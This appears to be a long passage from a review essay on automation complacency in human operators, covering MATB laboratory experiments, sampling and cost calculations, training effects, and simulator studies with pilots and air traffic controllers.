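$$P \le \frac{10}{T}$$

or 50% at 20 seconds and 33% at 30. This too is an illustration. It gives the most that a participant looking at that average rate could detect, because irregular looking wastes some looks. Someone who looks at random moments, on average once every 10 seconds, will look during only 63% of failures, compared with 100% for someone who looks exactly every 10 seconds.

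A participant who looks every 15 seconds but recognizes a displaced pointer only half the time has the same 33% detection rate as one who looks every 30 seconds and always recognizes it. Detection rates alone therefore can't show whether tracking keeps people from looking or from recognizing a displaced pointer when they do look.

The two calculations together suggest that tracking at the usual difficulty doesn't force anyone to miss failures. A participant could check the circle every 8 seconds, glance at the gauges in between and still see every failure, with a few seconds for fuel. People who detect 33% of failures under constant-reliability automation are either looking far less often than the tracking allows or looking without noticing. The 82% detection rate under variable reliability supports this conclusion without relying on the theorem.

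### The 1992 calibration

Before they studied automation, Parasuraman and colleagues measured how the MATB's tasks interfere with each other when people do all of them by hand. In the trial that set the tracking speed, the twelve volunteers only tracked, half with a joystick and half with a mouse. Tracking error rose with the cut-off frequency (F(2,16) = 6.35, p < 0.01). Joystick and mouse users did about equally well, and error did not fall reliably over three more five-minute blocks at the middle difficulty.

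This confirmed that a higher frequency makes tracking harder. It could not show whether harder tracking makes people miss gauge malfunctions, because the gauges weren't on the screen. The comparisons of supervision with and without manual tasks don't show this either, because they varied the number of tasks, not the difficulty of tracking. A direct test would keep the tasks and instructions the same and change only the frequency. If people miss malfunctions because they are looking at the circle instead of the gauges, they should detect fewer as the circle needs more frequent looks.

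In the main 1992 experiment, eight students did each of the three tasks alone, in every pair, and all together, for 10 minutes each. Half began with single tasks and worked up to three, and the other half went in the opposite order. The experimenters showed the students their results after each block.

Average performance on all three tasks got worse as students did more at once, but the evidence for these declines is uneven. Students identified nearly 100% of gauge malfunctions when they monitored only the gauges, and over 93% when they had one other task. Accuracy fell further with all three tasks, but the differences were not statistically reliable. With scores so close to the maximum and only eight students, the experiment had little chance of detecting a modest drop. The decline in fuel management wasn't reliable either, because performance varied so much between students.

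Response times show the interference more clearly. Adding tracking to the gauges delayed responses to malfunctions by an average of 1.47 seconds, adding fuel management delayed them by 1.75 seconds, and adding both delayed them by about 3.2 seconds. (The published table lists 1.67 for the last comparison, but its other entries imply 3.16.) The combined delay is almost exactly the sum of the separate delays, as one would expect if the participants looked at each task in turn and each added task postponed their next look at the gauges by a fixed amount. However, a sample of eight students is too small to establish this pattern.

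The sampling calculation also explains how responses could slow so much while accuracy barely changed. When students look at regular intervals, a malfunction goes unseen for half the interval on average. An extra delay of 3.2 seconds therefore suggests that the interval grew by about 6 seconds. If it grew from 3 seconds to 9, students would respond much later but still see every malfunction, because each one lasted 10 seconds. A little more work would push the interval past 10 seconds, and students would begin to miss malfunctions. An experimenter who counted only misses would not detect the slowing before that point, and would then see accuracy drop suddenly.

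Fuel management delayed responses to the gauges at least as much as tracking did, although it needs only occasional key presses. It also raised tracking error by about 205 units, compared with 134 for the gauges. Both fuel management and tracking require people to look at them, so continuous hand movement can't be the whole explanation.

Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not identify the source of the interference, but they favoured limited capacity as the explanation. Students tracked with the right hand and pressed keys with the left, and rarely had to respond to two tasks at once, so competition for the hands was an unlikely cause. They also argued that someone looking at the middle of the tracking window could take in the other windows, which were only a few degrees away.

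The argument about the hands is convincing, but the one about the eyes is weaker. Sharp central vision covers only about two degrees, and a malfunction appears on the gauges as a small shift in a pointer that never stops moving. A person might notice a red light from the corner of the eye but be unable to tell that a pointer is moving around the wrong position. The researchers also observed students moving their eyes from window to window, which suggests they needed to.

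### Moving the gauges to where people look

If the gauges' position on the screen causes the misses, moving them should help. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, put the automated gauges in the centre of the display, whereas earlier experiments had put them at the edge and the manual tasks in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did the usual manual tasks, six with constant-reliability automation and six with variable-reliability automation. The constant-reliability group still supervised the gauges poorly.

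This rules out the edge of the screen as the main cause, but the tasks could still compete for the eyes, since a participant watching the circle has to look away to read the gauges, wherever they are. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that participants had traded one task against another. If the constant-reliability group had missed failures because they were putting more effort into the manual work, they should have done that work better, although with six people in each group, a small advantage could have escaped notice. In the experiment that Gawron describes, the students who monitored worst also tracked worst, which also suggests that they weren't trading one task against the other.

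*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* reports another test of display position, in which eleven qualified pilots tracked, monitored systems and acquired targets. When the computer took over target acquisition, the experimenters moved the target display closer to the system-monitoring display, further from it, or to a neutral position. They expected the pilots to perform better and find the work less demanding when the two similar displays were close together, but the results did not confirm this. The pilots did track more accurately and respond faster on the monitoring task when the computer handled the targets.

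In 1997, Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking display so that participants could watch one area for both tasks. People still supervised constant-reliability automation poorly. This is the strongest evidence against a purely visual explanation, because looking at the circle now brought the gauges into view. The result fits both the single-pool and separate-resources theories, since both tasks still required visual judgement. It also fits the idea that people suppress whatever doesn't serve their current goal. But overlapping two displays doesn't make people read both at once, so looking at the circle probably still competed somewhat with looking at a pointer.

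Eye tracking can help distinguish failing to look from failing to notice. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) recorded eye movements while people supervised automated gauges in the same kind of multitasking experiment. They too found that people supervised highly reliable automation poorly, and did worse when no one had explained how it behaved. An explanation doesn't change the tracking task or the screen, so if it improves supervision, part of the loss must come from what people believe about the automation and how they plan where and when to look. Researchers have also tracked the eye movements of air traffic controllers, whose displays are closer to those of a working system.

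Learning can explain why variable reliability protects people who have the same manual work, which a limit on capacity or on looking can't explain by itself. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation (2000)* describes a computer simulation based on a network of simple connected units, which learns by adjusting its connections. The simulation reproduced four known findings: the basic loss under automation and the effects of variable reliability, task complexity, and giving the task back to the person from time to time. This makes it plausible that misses grow out of experience with the automation, with the manual tasks providing something else to attend to, but it doesn't show that people learn in the same way as the network.

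### Priorities, workload and gaze

Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, varied the priority of the tracking task while keeping the tasks on the screen the same. Their 48 participants used an open-source version of the MATB. In simulated stormy weather they had to put tracking first, and in good weather they had to treat all the tasks equally. In each kind of weather, participants either tracked by hand, supervised automatic tracking that never failed, or supervised automatic tracking that failed half the time. They always monitored the gauges by hand, so the experiment tests how tracking affects manual gauge monitoring.

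Putting tracking first reduced the average number of correct gauge responses by about 13%, from 5.37 to 4.66. Participants also responded to the gauges more slowly and let the fuel levels drift further from their targets. Yet they reported slightly less workload on the NASA-TLX when they put tracking first (11.28) than when they treated the tasks equally (11.84).

When tracking was fully automatic, by contrast, participants reported less workload and also caught more gauge malfunctions, with an average score of 5.22 compared with 4.77 when they tracked by hand. When only the priorities changed, participants missed more malfunctions while reporting less workload. Arnegard's finding that tracking raises NASA-TLX ratings therefore shows that participants feel busier, but not that feeling busier makes them miss malfunctions.

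In the eye-tracking data, when participants tracked by hand, about 39% of their fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in detail) fell on the tracking window and 18% on the gauges. When tracking was fully automatic, these shares were 19% and 24%. Participants had gained a good deal of time to look elsewhere, but the fuel window received about 60% of the additional fixations and the gauges only about 30%. Removing the joystick from a supervision experiment would likewise improve monitoring of the automated gauges only as far as people chose to look at them.

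Participants also kept looking at the tracking task when it was automated with full reliability and they weren't using the joystick. They fixated on the tracking window 281 times on average when they had to prioritize tracking, compared with 188 times when all tasks had equal priority. A task's importance can thus keep people looking at it even when it requires no manual control.

The scoring strengthened this effect. After each trial, participants received a score based on how often their eyes moved between tasks. They scored higher for switching less in stormy weather and for switching often in good weather. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people adopt a rewarded pattern of looking, but not how strongly a verbal instruction alone would affect them. This matters for the 1993 experiments, where the experimenters only told participants to focus on tracking and fuel.

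Automatic tracking that failed half the time freed almost no attention. Participants looked at the tracking window about as often as when they tracked by hand (465 and 476 fixations), and their gauge performance did not reliably improve. They had to be ready to take the joystick at any moment, so in this case supervising the automation was itself a competing visual task.

The radio task does not distinguish the explanations as a fully spoken task would, because participants heard the messages but had to respond by finding the radio window and setting a frequency by hand. They missed more messages when they put tracking first, which would count against competition for the eyes if the task had required only listening. But when they tracked manually, about 14% of their fixations fell on the radio window. Stasch and Mack use Wickens's model to suggest that automatic tracking helped by freeing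 visual-spatial capacity and manual responses for the other tasks. Their results fit that explanation but do not rule out a single pool or simple competition for the eyes.

When the unreliable automatic tracking failed, participants who were giving tracking priority also tracked more accurately in the first two seconds after taking over. Pilots similarly learn to fly the aircraft first, then navigate, communicate and manage the systems. A participant who neglects the gauges to keep the circle centred is doing roughly what a pilot under pressure should do. The resulting misses may be realistic for those moments, but they result from correct priorities as much as from poor supervision.

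### When ignoring the automation is reasonable

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. A person with several things to watch must sometimes look away from each of them, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some events. Reliable automation should also be checked less often than unreliable automation. In their view, researchers can show complacency only by working out how often people should check the automation and then finding that they check it less often.

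A small calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that each look at the gauges costs a participant an amount *c*, in effort or tracking error, and that each missed failure costs *m*. Failures come at a rate of λ a second and last 10 seconds, and the participant looks every *T* seconds, with *T* at least 10. The average cost per second is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \lambda m\left(1 - \frac{10}{T}\right) = \lambda m + \frac{c - 10\lambda m}{T}$$

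If 10λ*m* is greater than *c*, meaning that a miss counts for more than 1/(10λ) looks, the total loss falls as looks become more frequent, so the participant does best to look every 10 seconds and miss nothing. If 10λ*m* is less than *c*, the participant does best never to look.

The 1993 experiments had 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes. The table shows how much missing one would have to matter for watching the automation to be worthwhile.

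| Who handles the gauges | Events left for the participant, per 10 minutes | Watching pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, by hand | 16 | 3.75 looks |
| Automation, 56.25% reliable | 7 | 8.6 looks |
| Automation, variable reliability | 4.5 on average | 13.3 looks |
| Automation, 87.5% reliable | 2 | 30 looks |

A participant who thinks one miss is about as bad as five looks at the gauges should watch them when working by hand and ignore them under all the automated conditions. This behavior would meet the experiments' measure of automation complacency, even though the participant would have made no mistake by their own standards. The comparison with manual work shows that automation changes how people watch, but not that they watch too little.

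The calculation also shows that the objection can't fully explain the results. Participants supervised automation about equally badly at both levels of constant reliability but supervised variable automation well. That isn't the best policy, however harmful a miss is assumed to be. Ignoring the gauges at a constant 56.25% reliability makes sense only if a miss does less harm than 8.6 looks, and then the variable automation isn't worth watching either. Something else must have kept the variable-reliability group alert. They may have kept looking to learn how the automation was currently doing, because its reliability kept changing. People soon have little more to learn when reliability is constant.

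The model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the same question for a multitask flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best way was the same whatever the automation's reliability. The calculation above shows how this can happen, even though more reliable automation might seem to need fewer looks. If the penalty for a miss is more than 30 times the penalty for a look, looking every 10 seconds is best in every row of the table.

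When the modellers applied their costs to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently. This supports the claim that these people supervised the automation badly, not just differently. But their looking became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient, so the modellers concluded that complacency did not explain the poor supervision. That conclusion depends on the costs they chose. It also relies on a measure of efficiency across all the tasks together, so a person can become more efficient while still catching few of the automation's failures.

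In the laboratory, nothing happens when a failure goes unnoticed, and participants who have just heard that tracking and fuel come first have reason to treat a miss as minor. At work, operators do not decide alone how serious a miss is, and an airline treats one as very serious. Airline equipment fails far less often than the laboratory system, but a real fault also usually stays visible for longer than 10 seconds. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 hours and stays visible for 10 minutes, an operator who looks every 10 minutes will make 6,000 looks per failure. By the same reasoning as before, those looks are worthwhile if a miss would be worse than the effort of making them, as it plainly would be for a failing engine.

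A pilot who ignored the engine gauges because they had always been normal would be failing at oversight, even if a participant who ignored the MATB's gauges for the same reason was not. If the pilot checked the gauges on a sensible schedule and still missed a fault, that would not be the same failure, and it would be up to the designers to fix the problem. They could add an alarm or give the pilot fewer things to watch.

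## Whether unfamiliar participants distort the result

Most people who take part in these experiments have never flown an aircraft and have barely used the MATB. In the Navy experiment where participants repeatedly switched one task between manual and automatic control, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 non-pilots a short explanation and five minutes of practice before the measured sessions. To make the automatic fuel management perform like an expert, the same researchers modelled it on two laboratory staff members with more than 30 hours' experience of the fuel task. By that standard, the participants were still beginners when the experiment ended, because the measured sessions lasted only two hours in total.

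Molloy and Parasuraman acknowledged that their participants' inexperience limited what they could conclude from their single-failure experiment. Experienced people might have caught more failures. Critics often assume they would have, but some kinds of inexperience probably make people more watchful.

### What participants don't know

A naive participant usually knows little about the occupation, for example what falling oil pressure does to an engine or how long a crew has to deal with it. The apparatus, including the joystick, is new to the participant. So is the automation, including how often it fails and what a failure looks like. A participant may have some of these gaps and not others.

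| Person | Experience of the occupation | Experience of the apparatus | Experience of this automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in a first session | None | Minutes | What the experimenter has said |
| Student after an hour's practice | None | An hour | Perhaps a dozen failures |
| Pilot new to the MATB | Hundreds of hours or more | Minutes | What the experimenter has said |
| Operator at work | Years | Years | Long service with few or no failures |

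Pilots recruited for a MATB experiment have the occupational knowledge but are new to the software and its automation. An hour's practice makes students more familiar with the software but teaches them nothing about flying.

Unfamiliar apparatus probably makes people miss more failures. Someone still learning the joystick pushes too far and spends more time looking at the circle to correct the overshoot. Not knowing the occupation may have the same effect, because a displaced pointer means less to someone who has never depended on an engine. In *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, Singh, Singh and colleagues recount an earlier proposal that people prone to complacency show it only under certain conditions, including inexperience with the equipment, high workload, fatigue and poor communication.

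Unfamiliar automation is likely to have the opposite effect. Participants have usually heard that the automation is imperfect, and they can guess that the gauges in an experiment will sometimes go wrong. Operators, by contrast, may have seen their automation work reliably for years. Tan and colleagues warn that high reliability in the past may lead people to relax their monitoring. If the automation then gets worse without any signal, operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they keep working.

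A rule for estimating a probability from limited experience, Laplace's rule of succession, gives an idea of how different these expectations can be. After *n* malfunctions, of which the automation missed *k*, the estimated chance that it will miss the next one is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose a student practises with the 87.5% reliable gauges, which have 16 malfunctions every 10 minutes, and notices every failure. After 30 minutes the automation has missed 6 of 48 malfunctions, and the estimated chance that it will miss the next one is 14%. After an hour it has missed 12 of 96, and the estimate is 13%. An operator who has watched a device handle 5,000 events without failing would estimate 0.02%. People don't compute such estimates, but the example shows that doubling a student's practice barely changes the failure rate the student should expect, whereas long service with reliable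 equipment, which is what operators usually have, lowers it several hundredfold.

The effect of unfamiliarity also depends on whether a study is estimating how often people miss failures or how much a tracking task adds to the misses. If novices' alertness raised detection by 10 percentage points both with and without the tracking task, both detection rates would be too high, but the difference between them would be right. Clumsiness with the joystick can't cancel out because it hinders only the people who have to track, so it makes tracking look more damaging than it would be for practised users.

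Alertness may not affect both conditions equally either. In the 1993 experiments, people who only watched the gauges caught nearly 100% of failures. If they did so partly because they expected failures, operators without that expectation might miss some even with nothing else to do. The experiments would then understate how often people miss failures when they only watch, and so overstate how much of the problem comes from competing work.

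### Pilots on the students' task

Giving pilots and non-pilots the same battery is the most direct way to check whether occupational knowledge affects the result. Indramani Singh and others did this in work published in 1998, with pilots who had about 440 hours of flying. Both groups showed complacency, though the pilots detected more of the failures. The review by Singh and colleagues also describes pilots' complacency on this task as similar to non-pilots'.

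So ignorance of flying can't be the only reason students supervise the gauges badly. But the pilots detected more failures, which suggests that results from students exaggerate how many failures pilots would miss on the same screen. The pilots may have done better because flight training teaches a regular scan of the instruments, or because they found the joystick easier, which would have left them more time for the gauges. They may also have taken a task that resembles flying more seriously. It is hard to choose among these explanations without a measure of where they looked or how well they tracked before the test.

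Flying for 440 hours also does not make someone an expert in supervising automation. An airline pilot who flies 700 hours a year reaches that total within eight months, and hours in a small aircraft may be spent mostly flying by hand. The comparison is therefore better evidence about people trained to fly than about people with long experience of supervising automation.

Comparing pilots in one laboratory with students in another would be a poor substitute. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's non-pilots caught 82% of failures under variable reliability. In *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007), non-pilots caught 59% when the automation alternated between the same two reliability levels. A 23-point gap between pilots in one study and students in another might therefore have nothing to do with flying experience.

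*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, concludes from this kind of work that complacency occurs in both naive and expert participants and that simple practice does not overcome it. The first claim fits the pilot comparison, provided "expert" means expert in the occupation. The second claim rests on experiments that gave participants rather little practice.

### What an hour of practice changes

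Singh and colleagues gave 80 non-pilots, aged 19 to 25, ten minutes of manual practice and then 30 or 60 minutes of training with the gauges automated. They then spent an hour tracking and managing fuel by hand while supervising the automated gauges. The automation was 87.5% reliable throughout for half of the participants, and for the rest its reliability varied on the same schedule as in the 1993 experiments.

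| Training with the automation | Failures detected, constant reliability | Failures detected, variable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39% | 59% |
| 60 minutes | 43% | 59% |

Averaged over both kinds of reliability, the longer training raised detection from 49.1% to 50.8%, a difference well within chance (F(1,76) = 0.13). The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −8 to +11 percentage points for this difference. A large benefit from the extra half-hour of practice is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

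Individual scores varied a lot, with standard deviations of 34 to 37 points, partly because there were so few failures to catch. At 87.5% reliability, each ten-minute block contains two automation failures, so a participant can only score 0, 50 or 100% on a block.

The changes during the test hour are more informative than the comparison of training lengths. Participants tracked better in the second half-hour than in the first, and their average NASA-TLX workload rating fell slightly, from 61.0 before the test to 58.8 after it. Yet when the automation's reliability was constant, their detection of failures fell by 23% to 40% across the blocks. As in the 1993 experiments, practice at the manual tasks didn't reduce the number of missed failures.

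Participants may have tracked better by looking at the gauges less. The experimenters had told them to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, but had also required them to respond to any automation failure within ten seconds. Looking at the gauges less would reflect how they chose to divide their attention, rather than clumsiness.

In their summary of an experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh also mention no benefit from 60 minutes of training over 30. They do report that workload fell during the session when reliability was high and constant.

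Practising the tasks by hand doesn't seem to help either. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman gave participants 30 or 60 minutes of manual practice on all three tasks before automating the gauges, and the longer practice did not reduce complacency. In a later experiment that Singh and colleagues summarize, people who had more training reported less workload but did not detect reliably more failures. Critics of naive participants tend to conflate these two effects of training.

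An hour is still a small part of an operator's experience. On many tasks, people improve by a roughly constant proportion each time their total practice doubles, which psychologists call the power law of practice. Going from 30 minutes to an hour is one doubling, and going from one hour to about 1,000 takes ten more. If each of those ten doublings added the 1.7 points that Singh, Singh and Saha observed, detection would rise by 17 points. The 1.7 points may be chance, and detection rates need not follow the power law, but the calculation illustrates why a negligible effect from an extra half hour can't establish that years of practice would have a negligible effect.

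Practice can also improve scores because people work out what the experimenter is interested in. In the Navy experiment, participants reported about 30% of the automation's deviations after the first block and nearly 60% after the fourth. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was probably a cuing effect, in which their questions about deviations prompted people to watch for them. If the researchers were right, the rise did not reflect growing skill in supervision.

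The timing of manual work may matter more than the amount. In their review, Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy had participants supervise automated gauge monitoring for 40 minutes at a constant 87.5% reliability. One group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. A second group did so only if its members had caught fewer than 55% of failures so far, and a third continued with the automation. A tone and an on-screen message announced the change 30 seconds in advance. The groups had performed about equally well before the change, and detection improved after participants had monitored by hand for ten minutes.

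Ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session helped, but an extra half-hour of manual practice beforehand did not. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because people who had never learned to read the gauges would have gained more from the longer practice. More likely, the manual block reminded participants to check the gauges. This matters for operators too, because even someone with thousands of hours of experience could lose the habit of checking during a long spell of automatic operation.

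### Training in where to look and what to expect

In ordinary practice, people can keep looking at the display in the same pattern they started with. Variable-priority training is meant to change that pattern by varying which task matters most during practice, so that trainees learn to shift their attention deliberately. Metzger, Duley and others (2000) applied it to automation complacency and recorded eye movements as well as performance.

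People can change how they visually scan within a single experiment, as Stasch and Mack's participants did when they were scored for switching between tasks more or less often. Pilots similarly learn an instrument scan. If many of the students' misses come from failing to switch, the students' results may apply best to operators who were never trained to divide attention between manual work and automation.

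Training can also change what people believe about the automation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm, while others were only told that such misses might happen. Those who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer *omission errors*, which are failures to deal with a fault because the aid did not flag it.

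The experience did not make them less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis from the aid (a *commission error*). They had learned only about the kind of failure they had seen. So "experienced with the automation" is too vague a description of a participant, who may have learned to distrust the aid when it gives no alert but still trust its diagnoses.

This result conflicts with the statement in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias, which covers both omission and commission errors with imperfect decision aids. In one simulation, training that included misses evidently reduced omission errors, even if it didn't eliminate them. The experiment had 24 participants, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

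Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures had stronger effects than periods of correct operation. One failure may therefore undo much of the trust built up over a long period of correct operation. This makes participants who have recently seen several failures poor stand-ins for operators who have seen none, and suggests that the first failure in an experiment is the most useful for judging how operators would respond.

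However, MATB participants who seldom look at the gauges will miss automation failures and so cannot learn from them. General feedback on performance may not make up for this. In another experiment that Singh and colleagues review, participants given feedback suggesting success or failure did not differ reliably in how many automation failures they detected.

### An unmanned aircraft without complacency

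A US Federal Aviation Administration experiment compared pilots and non-pilots on a task closer to a real job and did not find the complacency its designer expected. For *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, Williams (2012) recruited 16 pilots with 73 to 3,000 flight hours (median 265) and 16 people with no flight experience. None of them had operated an unmanned aircraft, so the control station was new to everyone.

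Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes. In the automated version, the system followed the route by itself. In the manual version, participants changed heading and altitude by clicking buttons instead of using a joystick. Everyone also had to call out nearby traffic and, when asked, give the direction of the starting point. The heading control and the engine failed a total of four times during the flight, and participants responded by pressing a recovery button.

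Williams expected people with the automated version to respond more slowly, but they didn't. He considered whether 40 minutes was too short for complacency to develop, but noted that it had appeared after 20 minutes in the 1993 experiments. The automation's reliability was also constant, the condition that had produced complacency in those experiments. He suggested that the task may have been too simple.

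This experiment might not have produced it for two more specific reasons. First, the relevant numbers on the display turned red when something failed, and half the participants also heard an alarm, whereas a MATB gauge failure has no such signal. Second, participants in the automated version had little else to do, and people in that position also catch nearly every failure in the MATB.

The experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of automation or flight experience on misses, because only four of the 32 participants failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds. All four were working without sound, and they made up 25% of that group. Nobody who had the alarm and engine noise missed the failure. By the test Williams used, neither automation nor flight experience could have shown a significant effect unless all four had belonged to the same automation or experience group.

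Pilots did behave differently from non-pilots when they could detect a problem by watching. If the heading control failed, the aircraft slowly drifted off its commanded heading, and the numbers turned red once the difference reached 10 degrees. Three of the eight pilots without an audible alarm pressed the recovery button before the numbers turned red. No non-pilot did, and neither did any pilot with the alarm. Some people in both groups had evidently noticed the drift but waited with the cursor over the button, so early presses undercount early detection. Even so, the result suggests that some pilots check readings themselves when they have no audible alarm.

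Experience as a pilot also affected what participants thought worth correcting. At the start, the aircraft's heading was about 3 degrees off, enough to miss the next waypoint by 0.8 miles. Every pilot in the manual version corrected it, but several non-pilots did not, although the screen displayed their distance from the route. Williams doubted that only the pilots had noticed the error. A student who ignores a displaced pointer may also have seen it but thought no action was needed. An experiment that records only key presses would count this as a miss, and it would be wrong to attribute that miss to the tracking task.

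The same concern for accuracy caused one of the pilots to miss traffic. The pilot had zoomed the map in to one mile while trying to stay close to the route, so an approaching aircraft was outside the view. A non-pilot missed traffic that was on the screen, apparently while looking at another part of the display. Each counts as one miss, although the pilot's resulted from working hard at a part of the job that pilots learn to value.

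These differences may not come from flying. The pilots were almost five years older on average, more of them were men, and people who choose to become pilots may already be more careful than those who don't. Williams also didn't ask how much experience the pilots had with automation on board aircraft.

### What a study should report about its participants

It would be better to train each participant until tracking error has stopped falling and they can detect nearly all the gauge malfunctions by hand while tracking, because the same amount of practice doesn't make everyone equally skilled. A study should report that criterion, how long people took to reach it and how many never did. Readers could then see whether misses persisted after the joystick had become easy. Reporting detection separately for each block would also help, because misses should fall during the session if they come from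 inexperience and rise if they come from growing complacency.

A study should also report participants' experience in the occupation separately from their experience supervising automation, because total flight hours don't distinguish the two. The hours they spent with automation, and how often it failed, are more relevant to operator oversight.

Readers also need to know what the experimenters told participants about the automation's reliability, how many failures occurred during practice and how many of those each participant noticed. If the automation failed six times in practice, a participant who noticed all six failures begins the test expecting more, while someone who noticed only one may believe that the automation almost never fails.

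## Simulator studies with pilots and air traffic controllers

A pilot flying by hand in cloud already has a tracking task. With no visible horizon, the pilot keeps the aircraft level and on course by reading the instruments and correcting small drifts, while also talking to controllers and preparing for the next stage of the flight. An experimenter studying how that pilot supervises an automated engine monitor therefore doesn't have to invent competing work.

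Professionals also know when other work can wait. A controller, for example, can delay a routine call to deal with two converging aircraft. Their tasks affect one another too. An engine that loses power makes the aircraft slow down or descend, so a pilot who never looks at the engine gauge may still notice that something is wrong. In the MATB, a gauge malfunction has no effect on the tracking circle.

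### When the automation misses something

In 2001 Scott Galster and Raja Parasuraman tested general aviation (non-airline) pilots qualified to fly on instruments in a simulator. An engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS) monitored the engine and was supposed to report any malfunction. The pilots detected engine malfunctions less well with the system than when they monitored the engine themselves. This poorer detection counts as automation complacency by the measure used in the MATB experiments.

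So the effect doesn't depend on the MATB or on students. But the experiment can't show how much the flying contributed, because every pilot had to fly. Measuring that would require a second group of pilots who supervised the same engine while the autopilot or a colleague flew the aircraft.

Air traffic controllers do not use a joystick. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposal called Free Flight, under which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, the aid failed to report one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict better when working without the aid.

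Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded eye movements. The controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar less when they had the aid than when they didn't. Comparing the same people in both conditions matters because some controllers may look at the radar less than others. The result suggests that these controllers missed the conflict because they weren't looking, rather than because they looked and didn't notice it.

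Thackray and Touchstone's students, whose only task was to watch for conflicts, found the ones their aid missed about as often as students without an aid. Trained controllers, who also had traffic to manage, did worse with an aid. If inexperience were the main cause of complacency, the students should have been the ones who did worse. Competing work could explain the difference, but so could the traffic, the aid, or the controllers' greater readiness to rely on professional equipment.

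An experiment with one failure per session also produces very little data about how often people miss failures, because each controller contributes only one detection or one miss. If 10 of 20 controllers missed the conflict, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would run from about 27% to 73%. Researchers can't easily narrow that interval, because qualified controllers are scarce and a second failure in the same session would be less surprising.

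### Missed conflicts without an aid

Operators can miss things because they look too little, even when they have no automation to rely on. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (2025), Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues had 24 university students with no experience of air traffic control manage simulated traffic by hand. The students practised for an hour before completing six 16-minute scenarios. The researchers scripted two conflicts in the busiest scenario and measured how long each student looked at the aircraft involved.

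The easier conflict involved two aircraft that would come too close 140 seconds into the scenario. Students who failed to prevent it usually had not detected it. They spent less time looking at the two aircraft than successful students did, and did not intervene. The harder conflict involved three aircraft. Students who failed to prevent it looked at the aircraft for a long time and noticed the problem, but gave too few instructions to solve it.

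These results make the controllers' eye movements harder to interpret on their own. A person who misses a conflict will often have looked at it too little, with or without an aid. The evidence that automation played a part in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment is that controllers looked less when they had the aid. The harder conflict also involved the work of taking over, which the MATB leaves out. A controller who detects a conflict still has to find a safe change of altitude or speed and check that it doesn't create another conflict.

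Navia and colleagues increased the load by putting 12 aircraft on the screen instead of 6, and the students reported a higher workload. Adding aircraft is a more natural way to load a controller than tracking a circle, but it makes the results harder to explain because it both gives the controller more to do and makes any one pair of aircraft harder to find. A tracking task, however, leaves the monitored display as it was, so any change in detection must come from the extra work.

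### Whether an imperfect aid does harm overall

Studies that compare people with and without an aid often find that the aid helps, even when it makes mistakes. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, combined 34 such comparisons from 12 studies. Their best estimate was that an aid has to be correct 65% of the time before people do better with it, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had any result in which people performed worse with the aid.

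They left out the two experiments that best support the case against tracking with automation, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) and Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), because in their judgement neither had a condition without automation that was comparable enough to the conditions with it. That judgement fits the problem noted earlier, that the manual detection rate in the 1993 experiment seems to come from a short practice period.

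Sorting the 34 comparisons by the importance of the measured task reveals a pattern that bears on added load.

| Task on which performance was measured | Comparisons | Worse with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's only task | 19 | 0 |
| The main task among several | 3 | 0 |
| One of several tasks, but not the main one | 12 | 9 |

All nine harmful results came from people who had something more important to do. This pattern is consistent with aids causing harm mainly when other work competes with checking them. It is weak evidence, however, because the results come from only two studies by the same research group, which used similar simulated flying tasks and aids that were right only 60% to 80% of the time.

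The overall benefit doesn't contradict the finding that controllers miss more of an aid's failures. Suppose that an aid reports a proportion *r* of conflicts, and ignore false alarms. A controller detects a proportion *w* of the conflicts it reports, *f* of those it misses, and *m* of all conflicts when working without it. The aid improves overall detection if

$$r > \frac{m-f}{w-f}$$

If a controller detects 90% of conflicts without an aid, but with one detects all the conflicts it reports and only 50% of those it misses, the aid must report more than 80% of conflicts to improve overall detection. With an aid that reports 95%, the controller detects 97.5% of all conflicts. Airline passengers are better off with this aid, but an average over all conflicts would hide the drop from 90% to 50% in the controller's detection of those the aid misses.

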